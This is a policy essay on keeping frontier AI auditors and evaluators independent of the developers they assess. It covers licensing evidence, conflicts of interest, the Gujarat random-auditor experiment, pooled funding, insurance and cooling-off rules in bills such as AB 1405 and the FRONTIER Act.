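Gains in quality from stricter licensing are often hard to find. John Barrios (2022) studied US states as they raised the education needed for an accounting licence to 150 credit hours, in effect a fifth year of university. Fewer candidates entered the profession, strong ones as well as weak. By several measures, including their later careers, accountants who qualified under the stricter rule were no better than the others. Chiara Farronato and colleagues (2020), in *Consumer Protection in an Online World*, found that customers hiring people for home repairs cared about prices and reviews but little about licences. Stricter licensing was associated with higher prices but not with greater customer satisfaction.

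Licensing has worked better in some dangerous occupations. *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (D. Mark Anderson and colleagues, 2020) examined US midwifery laws from 1900 to 1940 and found that requiring a licence reduced maternal deaths by roughly 7%.

AI oversight is closer to midwifery than to home repair in that mistakes could be deadly and customers cannot easily judge the work. But states could require midwives to learn hygiene and other practices known to save lives. Frontier AI has much less settled knowledge of that kind, so a licence would be more likely to keep people out without making those who get one much better. The accounting study is probably the closest guide, and it does not support long educational requirements.

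These percentages are a poor guide to frontier AI evaluation because they come from large, established occupations, where someone refused a licence can often be replaced. If 300 people could do serious frontier evaluation, a 29% fall would remove 87 of them, more than METR's entire full-time staff. But a legal audit duty would increase demand at the same time, and a respected licence might attract people who now see no career in the field. None of these studies measured the effect of a licence introduced together with the demand for the work.

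A narrow licence would avoid much of the downside of licensing. The law could reserve one act, signing the opinion on a legally required audit, for licensed lead auditors and leave testing, research and specialist advice open to anyone. A talented young researcher with no credentials could then still break a model's safeguards, and a licensed colleague would answer for the finding.

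## Money and business ties between overseers and developers

An auditor can have reasons, mostly financial, to go easy on a developer, even if a licence shows that the auditor knows the work. Under the main American laws and bills, the developer would usually choose and pay its own overseer, who would hope to be hired again the next year.

### Which ties matter

| Tie | How it could bias a finding | Reasonable response |
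|---|---|---|
| Fee for the audit | The overseer may feel it owes the client a good result | Allow a fixed fee that does not depend on the result |
| Hope of repeat contracts | A harsh report may cost the overseer next year's work | Have somebody other than the developer choose |
| Consulting for the same client | A harsh report puts a larger contract at risk, or exposes the overseer's own bad advice | Disqualify the firm |
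| Shares or options in the developer | Good news may raise their value | Bar the holder from writing or signing conclusions |
| Shares in a competitor | Bad news about the developer may raise their value | Bar the holder from writing or signing conclusions |
| Donations from a developer's staff or investors | The overseer may avoid upsetting its donors | Refuse gifts from staff; disclose and limit gifts from investors |
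| Free computing and model access | The developer can withdraw them | Disclose them, and give overseers a legal right to access |
| Talks about a job | The overseer may want to impress a future employer | Take the person off the audit |
| A spouse or close relative at the developer | Household income and loyalty | Take the person off the audit |
| Friends at the developer | Reluctance to embarrass them | Disclose close friendships with people whose work is under review |

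It makes sense to disqualify an overseer that would gain directly from a favourable finding or would be checking its own work. Consulting for a developer can involve both. Koivula and Tlaie recall that Arthur Andersen earned millions from consulting for Enron while auditing its accounts, so an honest audit put far more than the audit fee at risk.

If only one person has the tie, that person can step aside (recusal) while the team carries on. Recusal works only if somebody else can do the job, which may not be true of an organisation with one biologist. Disclosure is best for ties that are weak or that hardly anybody in the field can avoid, but readers who learn about a tie know only to be careful, not how much to discount the findings.

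Publications that cover AI face similar questions about their journalists' ties. Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics* forbids staff to own AI funds or individual stocks in companies the publication covers, but allows broad index funds. A reporter whose spouse works for an AI company may not cover that company directly, but may write about its competitors with a disclosure. Staff do not have to disclose friendships. That exemption would be harder to defend for evaluators, because many of them have former colleagues at the developers.

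AEF-1, the evaluators' voluntary standard, relies heavily on disclosure. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, found several gaps in the standard. The AEF-1 checklist has a question about staff who currently work for the developer or a direct competitor, but none about people who recently left, recently consulted for the developer or are discussing a job there. METR could truthfully answer "No" to that question even though one of its evaluators was discussing a job at Anthropic while METR was assessing the company. METR disclosed these talks in its own report, which Bak-Coleman links to, although the checklist didn't require it. AEF-1 also includes a general duty to disclose relevant conflicts, but the evaluator decides which conflicts are relevant.

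Older fields have rules that could fill these gaps. The scientific journal PNAS treats competing interests as relevant if they occurred in the 48 months before submission. Two American heart associations also treat ties to makers of competing drugs as relevant. Guideline panel members with such ties may join the discussion but may not vote on the recommendations those ties affect.

### Shares that outlast the job

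Former employees of AI developers may leave with shares or options that they cannot sell for years. Suppose an evaluator earns $300,000 a year at a non-profit and still holds $2 million of a former employer's shares. If a damaging report lowered their value by 5%, she would lose $100,000, or four months' pay. A waiting period after employment does not remove this financial interest, because the shares may be worth as much or more when it ends.

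An evaluator who holds shares in a private developer could best remove the conflict by selling them, but shareholders in private companies often need the company's consent to sell, or must wait for a sale it organises. The developer may then have some control over when she gets her money. A blind trust would not help much, because she would know what was in it and the trustee would face the same limits on selling. Irrevocably promising the shares to charity would end her personal gain, but she would presumably still want the charity to receive more.

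Barring everyone with unsold shares would deprive the field of too much expertise, but overseers could adopt a compromise based on the heart associations' rule. A former employee with shares could explain how the systems work and suggest tests, while colleagues without shares wrote and signed the conclusions. The former employee should also disclose the approximate size of the holding, since $5,000 is unlikely to sway anyone but $5 million might. Developers could offer to buy back the shares of anyone who joins an overseer, at a price set by an outside valuer so that they could not use the offer as a favour.

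### What the laws and bills say

| Rule | Payment by the developer | Ownership and other ties |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, compliance auditors | Allowed, but neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the result | Neither side may have a financial interest in the other |
| FRONTIER Act, licensed IVOs | The developer hires the IVO; the bill leaves conflict rules to regulations | The IVO must show independence from the AI industry |
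| SB 813, designated IVOs | Allowed at "reasonable market rates", but may not depend on the result | The IVO may not depend on the assessed party or its affiliates for operations or management |
| AB 1405, registered auditors | Allowed if reasonable | No tie that would reasonably be expected to impair independence; no auditing of one's own work; no job talks during the audit |

A ban on pay that depends on an audit's findings is sensible but easy to satisfy. Both the auditor and the developer know that the developer might not rehire the auditor next year after a harsh report, even if the contract doesn't mention it.

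The July text of the FRONTIER Act from the U.S. House of Representatives does not define "financial interest". The ban clearly covers an audit firm that owns part of a developer or has received investment from one, but whether it covers a large consulting contract is less clear. The clause applies to the audit firm and not expressly to its staff, so an individual auditor who still owned shares in the developer could perhaps work on the audit as long as the report listed the conflict.

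The market-rate clause in SB 813 (text published by CalMatters) would make it harder for a developer to reward a friendly IVO with an inflated fee. But the market rate will be hard to determine when there are only a few buyers and sellers. The clause also doesn't address fees that are too low to pay for proper work.

AB 1405 has the broadest general conflict-of-interest rule. The version on CalMatters bars any interest or relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair the auditor's objectivity, which could include a stake in one of the developer's competitors. It also forbids auditors from evaluating anything they materially designed, developed, implemented or operated for the developer, so an evaluator that had written a company's safety tests could not later audit those tests.

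A milder kind of self-review will be hard to avoid. AB 1405 requires auditors to describe, where appropriate, measures that would fix the problems they find, and a federal IVO would have to judge corrections it had recommended itself. If the corrections failed, an IVO that reported this would be admitting to bad advice and could lose its licence. It would be safer for a different team to check the corrections.

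### Independence from one company or from the industry

Most of these rules concern ties between an overseer and the company it is examining. The federal test for IVOs is wider because it requires independence from "the artificial intelligence industry". Goodfire, a company that studies how AI models work internally, illustrates the difference. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and in November 2026 OpenAI announced Goodfire as one of its embedded assessors, according to Bak-Coleman. It is unclear from the public announcements whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire.

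If Anthropic still holds its stake in Goodfire, a clause in the FRONTIER Act would bar Goodfire from doing Anthropic's compliance audit but not OpenAI's. An IVO licence would be harder to get, because the Under Secretary would have to find that Goodfire was independent of the whole industry. AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose the stake when assessing OpenAI but would not bar the work on that ground alone.

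The wider test makes sense because a stake in a competitor could make an evaluator too harsh, and because developers share interests. An evaluator that earns a fifth of its income from each of five developers could afford to lose any one of them, but it might hesitate to publish evidence that a safety technique all five rely on does not work.

Taken literally, however, the wider test would disqualify every IVO. Very large developers would have to hire IVOs, so an IVO's income would come from the AI industry as soon as it started work. The bill doesn't specify how much industry income is too much, or whether the industry includes chipmakers, cloud companies and consultants that sell AI tools. The Under Secretary would have to settle both questions in regulations, which must also require IVOs to report their sources of funding and audit their own leaders and staff for conflicts. The same conflict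 rules would apply to subcontractors, so an IVO could not avoid them by passing the work to a firm with closer ties.

A workable definition might allow developers to pay overseers for assessments, but not to invest in them or form consulting or sales partnerships with them. This would probably exclude some of the large consulting firms, which is a loss when overseers are scarce. Those firms could still supply staff for work that does not require a licence.

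### The September 2026 letter

The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter endorsing rules of this kind, appeared on 18 September 2026 with more than 100 signatures, and the total later passed 200, according to Jefferson Public Radio. The signatories included the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, a former OpenAI whistleblower and the heads of Transluce, Vals AI and AVERI. Some signatories therefore run organisations that could be hired under the terms they propose.

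The letter concerns evaluators who work inside developers. Its first condition is that frontier AI companies should not own or govern the organisations that evaluate them, or have other significant commercial business with them. Under the same condition, evaluators should keep full editorial control, disclose and reduce conflicts of interest, and accept no payment or reward that depends on their findings.

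The other conditions are:

- several evaluation organisations with different expertise at each company;
- openness about methods, findings, access and terms;
- protection against retaliation, including lawsuits and loss of funding;
- access equivalent to that of highly privileged employees.

The condition on other business is stricter than any express requirement in SB 813. Accenture, which also promotes Anthropic's tools, would fail it if that business is significant. But the signatories did not object to developers paying or choosing evaluators. They asked for funding that would continue after an unflattering report but did not say who should provide it. Reuters reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* that experts see developers' power to choose their own reviewers as a threat to independence.

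### METR's rules in practice

METR has gone further than the letter by refusing all payment from developers. METR's *Why donate?* describes independent funding as part of how it keeps its research accurate. According to METR's donation page, its ban on gifts from developers' employees also covers gifts made "at the direction of" an employee, which prevents employees from sending money through a charitable fund.

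METR's earlier rule was looser. Its founder, Beth Barnes, wrote in a post that METR was open to donations from AI company employees who were not senior decision-makers, as long as these gifts made up less than half of its funding. Under that rule, METR could have received nearly half its funding from people whose wealth was tied to the companies it assessed, even if no single donor had much influence.

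METR promises to reduce any remaining conflicts where possible and disclose the rest in its reports. Under its policy, quoted in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), staff should write down the full details of a potential conflict and consider whether a reasonable outsider who read them would have "materially less trust in the assessment". This is a good test, but METR's own staff apply it.

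The rules do not exclude donors who have invested in AI companies, and this caused a public dispute in 2026. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* described a claim by the writer Kevin Bass that Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's stake in Anthropic helps fund foundations that support METR. Protos did not check the claim. Moskovitz replied that his foundation holds all the shares and that he does not personally benefit from them. Alexander Berger, who runs the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, wrote that the shares had not gone to his organisation.

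El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR* reports that METR's funders include Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation, Pew Charitable Trusts and organisations linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with charitable resources. It also reports that David Sacks, a technology adviser to the Trump administration, has questioned METR's links to people and investors connected with Anthropic.

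Forbes put the donated holding at no more than 0.8% of Anthropic, worth up to $7.7 billion at the company's May valuation. A 1% rise in Anthropic's value would add as much as $77 million to the holding, slightly more than all the commitments METR announced for the six months to August. This is still a weaker tie than a fee from Anthropic, because it could bias a report only if METR believed that the donor wanted a favourable finding, that the finding could affect Anthropic's value, and that future grants depended on it.

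Bak-Coleman thinks the structure matters more than anyone's intentions, and wonders how people would feel about a similar arrangement for oil or tobacco companies. That is a reasonable worry about appearances. METR could address much of it by publishing what share of its income each large donor provides and any stake that donor is known to hold in a developer, and by limiting how much any one investor may give.

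Free computing and access are a bigger problem because METR can't easily replace them. A developer can also use access as a reward. Reuters reported that SecureBio has the lowest of Anthropic's three levels of access and that Anthropic would consider giving it more after its current review. This gives SecureBio a reason to keep Anthropic happy, even if Anthropic is only extending trust step by step.

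### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on what happens when someone other than the audited firm chooses and pays the auditor comes from pollution control. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment run with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, plants there with high pollution potential had needed a yearly audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year to measure pollutants in its waste water and chimney gases.

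The system already had many of the safeguards that people now propose for AI. Auditors had relevant degrees and worked in teams of four, which the regulator recertified every two years. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, and a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row. The regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports.

Few people trusted the audit results. Plants reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but the researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000. Some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

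The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers picked about half of them at random for a new system:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the average cost and leave a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, typically about ten days later.
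- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. The researchers could then compare the auditors' reports with the actual pollution from both groups of plants.

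Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below it, where they presumably attracted less attention. Under the new system, these false reports fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

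Average pollution from the plants also fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings vary), with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far over the limit, so those plants faced the greatest risk from an honest report.

Duflo and colleagues tested the new system as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each part contributed. They found some non-randomized evidence that the accuracy payments helped separately in the second year. The parts also supported one another. For example, repeat checks alone would have been a weak incentive while auditors could still win more clients by being known for leniency.

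### What it can show about AI

The result suggests that qualifications, rotation and the threat of removal may not be enough while companies choose and pay their auditors. It also exposes a weakness in SB 813's wording, because a rule allowing fees at market rates would have changed nothing in Gujarat, where the market rate was too low to pay for a proper audit.

Other parts of the experiment are harder to copy. A second team could measure the same pollutant at the same outlet with the same equipment, and a large difference was a sign that something was wrong. But two competent teams could honestly disagree about whether a frontier model is safe. An overseer's pay should therefore not depend on agreeing with a second team about safety, because everyone would learn to give the expected answer. Repeat checks would work better for narrower questions, such as whether a test produces the reported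 score or whether the developer's records support a statement in the audit.

The chance of being checked also depends on the number of audits. If each plant had a separate 20% chance of a repeat visit, a team auditing 15 plants would have about a 96% chance of at least one. At the same rate, an AI overseer that wrote two reports a year would have a 64% chance of no repeat check that year. With so few AI audits, a second team should check part of every one.

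There may be less false reporting to remove from AI evaluations than from the Gujarat audits, because the main complaints about AI evaluators concern caution, access and undisclosed ties, not invented measurements. The Gujarat plants also had reason to clean up because the regulator could fine them or shut them down. Better AI audits will do less good where nobody can act on the results.

### Who should pay, and who should choose?

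Brundage and colleagues discuss several alternatives to payment by the auditee, including insurers, industry levies and pools run by a regulator, but recommend none of them because there is so little evidence. Koivula and Tlaie propose a pooled fund. Each leading developer would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10 million to $50 million per company by their 2025 estimate. An independent non-profit would run the fund, choose the assessors and pay them. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, told Jefferson Public Radio that companies and governments should pool money in this way. She fears a repeat of the period before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond sellers could shop for the rating they wanted. Anthropic has also endorsed pooling.

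A pooled fund stops tying each fee to a single report, but its managers could still become dependent on the industry. If contributions are voluntary, a developer that dislikes the findings can stop paying. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum provide the initial money, which would give the developers' industry body an early influence. A compulsory levy would be safer. The managers would also have great power over a small field, because an evaluator they disliked might have no other source of funding. They should therefore publish their reasons for each choice.

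Pooling the money would achieve much less if developers still chose the assessors. Random assignment worked in Gujarat partly because dozens of audit firms could do roughly the same job. In AI, a random choice might send a specialist in deception to assess biological risk, or require a developer to open its most sensitive systems to a firm with poor security. It could also replace an evaluator who had spent months learning a developer's systems. Having a regulator choose from a shortlist of qualified overseers would be more practical. The developer could object to an overseer's conflict of interest or weak security, but not to its reputation for harshness.

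The FRONTIER Act would let very large developers choose their own IVOs, but the Under Secretary could order an extra assessment at any time to reproduce or validate earlier findings, similar to Gujarat's repeat checks. The bill doesn't require a different IVO to do the extra assessment, and this power would be much less useful if the original IVO could check its own report.

Another remedy is to limit the share of an overseer's income that comes from one client. The international ethics code for accountants requires an outside review when a listed client supplies more than 15% of an audit firm's fees for two years in a row. A specialist AI overseer would need at least seven clients to stay below 15%, even if they all paid equal fees, and there may not be seven frontier developers willing to hire it. It could take other work, such as testing AI tools for banks, but this would draw its experts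 away from frontier models.

Such a limit would also favour giant consulting firms, because even a large AI contract is a small part of their revenue. The partner in charge might still depend on that client for a bonus or promotion, so the limit should apply to the partner's own client list as well as to the firm. It should also count both consulting and audit fees.

Insurance would change the incentives more. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that developers should have to carry liability insurance, so that the insurer assessing the risk would lose its own money if it judged badly. The article objects to schemes in which developers typically pick and pay their certifiers. One such scheme is Connecticut's pilot, under which the state may approve up to five IVOs whose certification would help companies in court. Unlike an insurer, an IVO licensed under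 the FRONTIER Act would be immune from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe it had failed to foresee.

An insurer, however, cares only about losses it has to pay. Suppose a policy covers $1 billion, and a safeguard would reduce the yearly chance of a $50 billion disaster by one in a thousand. The safeguard would prevent an average of $50 million in harm a year, but save the insurer only $1 million. At $20 million a year, it would be well worth having, but the insurer would have little financial reason to insist on it. A higher coverage limit would narrow the gap, but insurers may refuse to offer one. Koivula and Tlaie note that AI risks, unlike a car crash, could be systemic and global, which means that many claims might arrive at once. They also think insurance would need strong liability laws, since an insurer would have little to pay if courts did not hold developers responsible.

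Insurers might also compete for customers by being lenient, especially after several years without a disaster. Insurance therefore seems more useful for smaller, frequent harms, where insurers can learn from claims, than for the catastrophes the FRONTIER Act focuses on. A compulsory levy is probably a better starting point for catastrophes, with a regulator choosing the overseer and a second team repeating part of the work.

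None of these payment schemes would stop a developer from using access as a reward. The FRONTIER Act separately requires very large developers to give their IVOs timely access to unredacted records, staff and systems, with penalties of up to $1 million a day for refusing. That would protect an IVO during an assessment, though the developer could still replace it afterwards. Unlicensed evaluators, including non-profits that test models voluntarily, would still depend on developers' goodwill for access.

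## How a cooling-off period works

A cooling-off period is a set time that must pass between working for a developer and overseeing it, in either order. An entry rule applies to people moving from the developer to oversight, and an exit rule applies to people moving the other way. Legislators often write both rules with the same number of months, but they guard against different things. California's AB 1405 began with an exit rule, added an entry rule, and then lost most of the exit rule shortly before it passed.

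### Moving in and moving out

If an evaluator hires a safety researcher from a developer and sends her to audit that developer, she may have to judge safeguards she designed herself. She may also feel loyal to her old team, or bitter towards it, and she may hold shares she can't yet sell.

Waiting helps with some of these conflicts. Her own work matters less as the developer replaces it, although a safety policy she wrote could stay in force for years. Loyalty probably fades more slowly. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) report in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that the pool of qualified evaluators overlaps heavily with developers' staff, and that the two groups often have social networks and views about AI risk in common. A year at a different employer won't change much of that, and it won't resolve the conflict created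 by her shares.

When an evaluator leaves to work for the developer, most of the harm comes before the move. An evaluator who hopes for a job there may drop or soften a criticism while she is still writing the report. An exit rule weakens that temptation by making the reward later and less certain. If she has to wait a year, a manager who was grateful for her report may have hired someone else by then.

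Other problems start once she joins the developer. She knows the evaluator's private test questions and the weak points in its methods, so she could help the developer prepare for the next assessment. Her former colleagues may also find it hard to press her for documents. If she joins a rival instead, the developer she assessed may worry that she will take its secrets with her. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) lists contractual cooling-off periods among the ways to protect a developer's intellectual property. It also proposes a cooling-off period before an evaluator joins a developer she assessed, or one of its competitors, to reduce the incentive to soften findings.

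### What happened to AB 1405

AB 1405 is the best record of legislators working on this problem for AI. CalMatters publishes every version.

| Version | Entry: from developer to auditor | Exit: from auditor to developer |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | No rule | No job with the auditee within 12 months of completing the audit |
| April and July 2025 | No audit if the auditee employed the auditor in the previous 12 months | Same as February |
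| August 2026, as signed | No assigning a person who, in the previous 12 months, held a job at the auditee with material responsibility for, or participation in, the subject of the audit | No seeking, negotiating for or accepting a job with the auditee while taking part in the audit |

The entry rule came from the Assembly's privacy committee, chaired by the bill's author, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan. In its April 2025 analysis, the committee said the rule was meant to keep audits free of conflicts of interest. In July, the Senate Judiciary Committee said both 12-month rules were meant to prevent "possible collusion", the only reason it gave.

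The bill then stalled for a year. The Senate rewrote it on 25 August 2026, and both houses passed the new text five days later. Neither analysis written for the final votes explains why the rewrite shortened the exit rule. The Senate's analysis mentions new standards for auditors and refined definitions "among other changes". The Assembly's lists three Senate amendments, on the start date, accountants and the agency's power to investigate, but not this one. The industry objections that the committees quoted were about other matters, such as whistleblower protections and the immaturity of AI auditing. Anthropic joined the list of supporters in the week of the rewrite, but neither analysis connects the company to the shorter rule.

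The drafters most likely modeled the change on accountancy rules. The accountants' code, which the same amendments accept in place of the Act's own independence rules, requires an audit team member who is considering a job with the client to report it and step off the audit. The Act now requires something close to this of everyone else. This is a guess, and the change could be explained equally well if the drafters wanted to avoid shrinking a small field.

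The rewrite fixed a drafting problem. The 2025 text applied both rules to "an enrolled AI auditor", which could be a person, a partnership or a corporation. If a firm enrolled, it was unclear whether the rules covered its staff as individuals. The text could also be read to mean that a developer "employed" a firm by hiring it for one annual audit, and so might not be able to use it again the next year. The signed Act refers to individuals wherever it deals with past or future jobs.

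Each version, though, leaves a gap in its rules on auditors' next jobs. The 2025 text made an auditor wait a year before taking a job but let her negotiate for it during the audit. The signed Act bans those negotiations but has no waiting period, so she can begin them as soon as she has signed the report. A sensible rule would include both the ban and the wait. The state agency that runs the register can adopt further standards on independence, so it could try to restore the waiting period by regulation.

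### Rules for auditors and monitors

Section 206 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the 2002 law that also created the PCAOB, is an exit rule aimed at the audit firm. A firm may not audit a listed company if the company's chief executive, finance chief, controller, chief accounting officer or somebody in an equivalent post worked for the firm and took part in the company's audit during the year before the current audit began. The person can take the job at any time, but the firm loses the client. Enron's chief accounting officer had come from Arthur Andersen, its auditor.

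European Union law puts the duty to wait on the individual. The partner in charge of auditing a listed company, bank or insurer must wait at least two years before taking a key management post there or joining its board or audit committee. At other companies the wait is at least one year. Other people who worked on the audit must also wait a year if they are approved auditors.

The US Justice Department has a stricter rule for corporate monitors. A monitor is an outsider whom a company accepts, usually as part of settling a criminal case, to check that it has changed its conduct. The company must certify that it will not employ or affiliate with the monitor for at least three years after the monitorship ends. The department's Criminal Division raised the minimum from two years to three in March 2023. It rewrote its monitor policy in May 2025, mainly to make monitors rarer and cheaper, and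 appears to have kept the three years. A long wait makes sense because a monitor has wide discretion and a company in legal trouble badly wants a good report. An overseer deciding whether a frontier model is safe enough to release would be in a similar position.

The rules for financial auditors mostly set no fixed waiting period for people who join from a client. In the United States, a former employee of the client may not take part in an audit, or be in a position to influence it, if it covers any period when she worked there. The EU has a similar rule, which applies where the old job could cause, or appear to cause, a conflict of interest.

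Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods in both directions for AI auditors, but their discussion of independence doesn't specify a length. They say a long wait might be too restrictive in such a small field, in which case recent employees could work as subcontractors on a narrow technical question under someone else's leadership. Auditors would have to justify any departure from normal practice and disclose it prominently.

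### How long, and counted from when

A fixed number of months is easy to apply, but it does not always prevent people from reviewing their own work. Suppose a researcher leaves a developer on 31 March 2028, and in February 2029 an auditor starts checking whether the developer followed its safety policy during 2028. AB 1405 could keep her off the audit until the end of March. If she joined in April, she could help judge the three months of 2028 when she worked there. The financial auditors' rule would bar her from the 2028 audit entirely, but she could join the audit of 2029, which might begin in February 2030, 22 months after she left.

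The financial auditors' rule can also be the more lenient one. If the task is to test a model that the developer began building after she left, no part of her employment falls within the period under review, so she could start at once. That is too soon if the worry is that she is still loyal to the developer. A reasonable combination would bar her from reviewing her own work or any period when she was employed there, and would also require a minimum wait of perhaps six months.

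For exit rules, when the cooling-off period starts matters nearly as much as how long it lasts. The 2025 text of AB 1405 counted the period from the completion of the audit. This works for a single audit with a final report, but Charnock and colleagues recommend that some assessments run continuously, and the period would never start for an assessment that never ends. The EU avoids this problem by counting from the day the person stops working on the client's audit.

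Section 206 counts 12 months back from the start of the current audit, so the wait can exceed a year. Say an auditor last works on a client on 1 April 2028 and becomes its finance chief 13 months later, on 1 May 2029. If that year's audit began on 1 March 2029, she worked on the client in the 12 months before it began, and her old firm has to withdraw. In practice, the client has to complete a full audit cycle without her before it can hire her and keep the firm as its auditor.

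### Which jobs count

Under the signed version of AB 1405, whether a former employee has to wait depends on what she did in her old job. Somebody who ran the developer's payroll can audit its safety testing the day after she leaves, while the engineer who built the tests has to wait. This is much better than the 2025 wording, which made no distinction between them. Cases in between are harder to decide because the Act doesn't define "material" participation. A researcher may, for example, have commented on a draft of the safety policy and attended two meetings about it. The audit firm would decide first whether that counts, and it may be short of staff. US securities rules are more precise in one respect. Under them, ten hours or less of work on the client's audit doesn't count for section 206, unless the person was one of the two most senior partners on it.

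A cooling-off rule also has to define which new jobs it covers. Section 206 covers only a company's top few executive jobs because the people in them control what goes into the accounts. A developer is much more likely to hire an evaluator as a researcher than as its finance chief, so a law that copied Section 206's list of jobs would miss most of the moves that matter in AI. The 2025 text of AB 1405 covered any employment, but it might not have covered a consulting contract or a seat on an advisory board. The Justice Department's wording, which includes being "affiliated with" the monitor, is harder to get around.

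### One developer or all of them

AB 1405 has only ever applied its waiting periods to the company under audit. A waiting period that covered every frontier developer would restrict auditors far more. If there are five developers, somebody who leaves one of them can audit the other four immediately under a single-company rule, but an industry-wide rule would bar her from auditing any of them for a year.

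An industry-wide exit rule has a similar drawback and does little to prevent biased findings. An evaluator has no obvious reason to flatter one developer to get a job at another, and might even please the second by being harsh about the first. The better argument for including competitors is secrecy, since somebody who has spent months looking at a company's training methods could be very valuable to a rival. That is a reason to make that person wait before joining a competitor, but not a colleague who only read the safety policy and interviewed staff.

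The one exception is when developers all dislike a certain kind of finding, because an evaluator who wants to work anywhere in the industry may then avoid it. A rule about a single employer can't help with that, and an industry-wide wait long enough to help would probably drive people out of evaluation.

### The person or the whole firm

AB 1405 forbids an audit firm to "assign" the former employee to the audit, but her colleagues can still carry it out. Section 206 disqualifies the whole firm, which gives every partner a reason to care where former staff go to work. A large accounting firm can survive losing one client, but an evaluator with 50 staff may have only a few developers to assess. Losing one for a year because a junior researcher took a job there would be a severe penalty for something the evaluator could not prevent. A developer could also use a rule that disqualified the whole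 firm to get rid of a critical evaluator by hiring from its team.

But the narrower approach has a gap. Suppose an evaluator's chief executive left a job at a developer six months ago. He isn't assigned to the audit of that developer, but he approves the audit's budget and decides whether the lead auditor is promoted. AB 1405's 12-month rule doesn't clearly cover him, although the bill's general ban on relationships that would impair independence might. The American rule for financial auditors covers people in a position to influence the audit, and it would be sensible to copy that part.

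### Exceptions and pay

In some organisations, the only person who can do a particular job will have come from a company that triggers the cooling-off period. The signed version of AB 1405 has no waiver, but other rules do. Under section 206 as regulators apply it, a company can hire its former auditor in an emergency if its audit committee decides that this is in investors' interests. US law also makes senior bank examiners wait a year before working for a bank they examined, but the head of their agency can waive this requirement after certifying in writing that the waiver would not harm the integrity of supervision.

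The bank examiners' version is the better model because an agency head has less of a stake in whether an exception is granted than a developer's own directors do. For AI, the body that registers or licenses overseers could grant exceptions and publish each one with its reasons. It should first ask whether the person is needed as an auditor or only as a source of information.

An entry wait usually costs the individual nothing, since the evaluator can assign her to other companies in the meantime. An exit wait may leave her without a salary, unless her employer keeps her on for work unconnected with the developer. Employers in British finance often use garden leave, in which a departing employee stays on the payroll but does no work. If an evaluator lost five people a year to developers and paid each of them $300,000 for an idle year, garden leave would cost it $1.5 million annually. The developer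 hiring them could easily afford this, but the rule is supposed to prevent developers from paying people who have just assessed them. A pooled fund could pay instead. Limiting the wait to those who led the audit or signed its conclusions would also reduce the cost.

### Who pays for breaking the rule

Job changes are fairly easy to spot because most people announce them. Punishing a breach of an exit rule is harder because the person has left the profession the regulator oversees. The 2025 text of AB 1405 set no penalty of its own for an auditor who took a job too soon. Removal from the register under the signed Act would hardly matter to someone who now works for a developer and doesn't plan to return to auditing.

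The older rules hold different parties responsible. Section 206 penalises the audit firm, which still needs clients. The Justice Department holds the company to its promise. Bank examiners who break their rule face removal from the bank, an industry ban of up to five years and a fine of up to $250,000. For AI, putting the duty on developers would probably be most effective, because there are only a few of them, they know whom they are hiring, and they will keep needing overseers. The evaluator can carry the duty on entry, because it decides who joins each audit team.

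Job negotiations are much harder to detect than job changes. Enforcing AB 1405's ban on negotiating during an audit will depend mainly on people reporting themselves, or on colleagues reporting them under the Act's whistleblower protections. Auditors could make the ban easier to enforce by having each team member sign a statement, at the start of the audit and again before the report goes out, that they have not had any such negotiations.

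### Why a contract may not be enough in California

Because the law requires no waiting period for departing staff, an evaluator might try to write one into its employment contracts. Such a term would almost certainly be unenforceable in California. Section 16600 of the state's Business and Professions Code voids any contract that restrains a person from engaging in a lawful profession, trade or business, with a few exceptions such as the sale of a company.

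The leading case involved Raymond Edwards, a tax manager in Arthur Andersen's Los Angeles office. He had signed an agreement that barred him, for 18 months after leaving, from doing the same kind of work for any client he had recently served. In 2008 the California Supreme Court held the agreement invalid and refused to make an exception for narrow restraints. Since 2024, state law has explicitly treated such clauses as void in employment, however narrow they are and wherever the employee signed. An employer that includes one is breaking the law, and the employee can sue.

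This is why the 2025 exit rule in AB 1405 was written to apply "notwithstanding" section 16600. The section covers contracts and might not have applied to a statute anyway, but the wording removed the doubt. The Senate deleted that wording along with the 12-month exit rule. California therefore has no statutory wait after an audit, and evaluators there can't safely write one into their contracts. METR is based in Berkeley, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters in the state. Section 16600 would also be an obstacle to the contractual waits that Charnock and colleagues suggest for protecting intellectual property.

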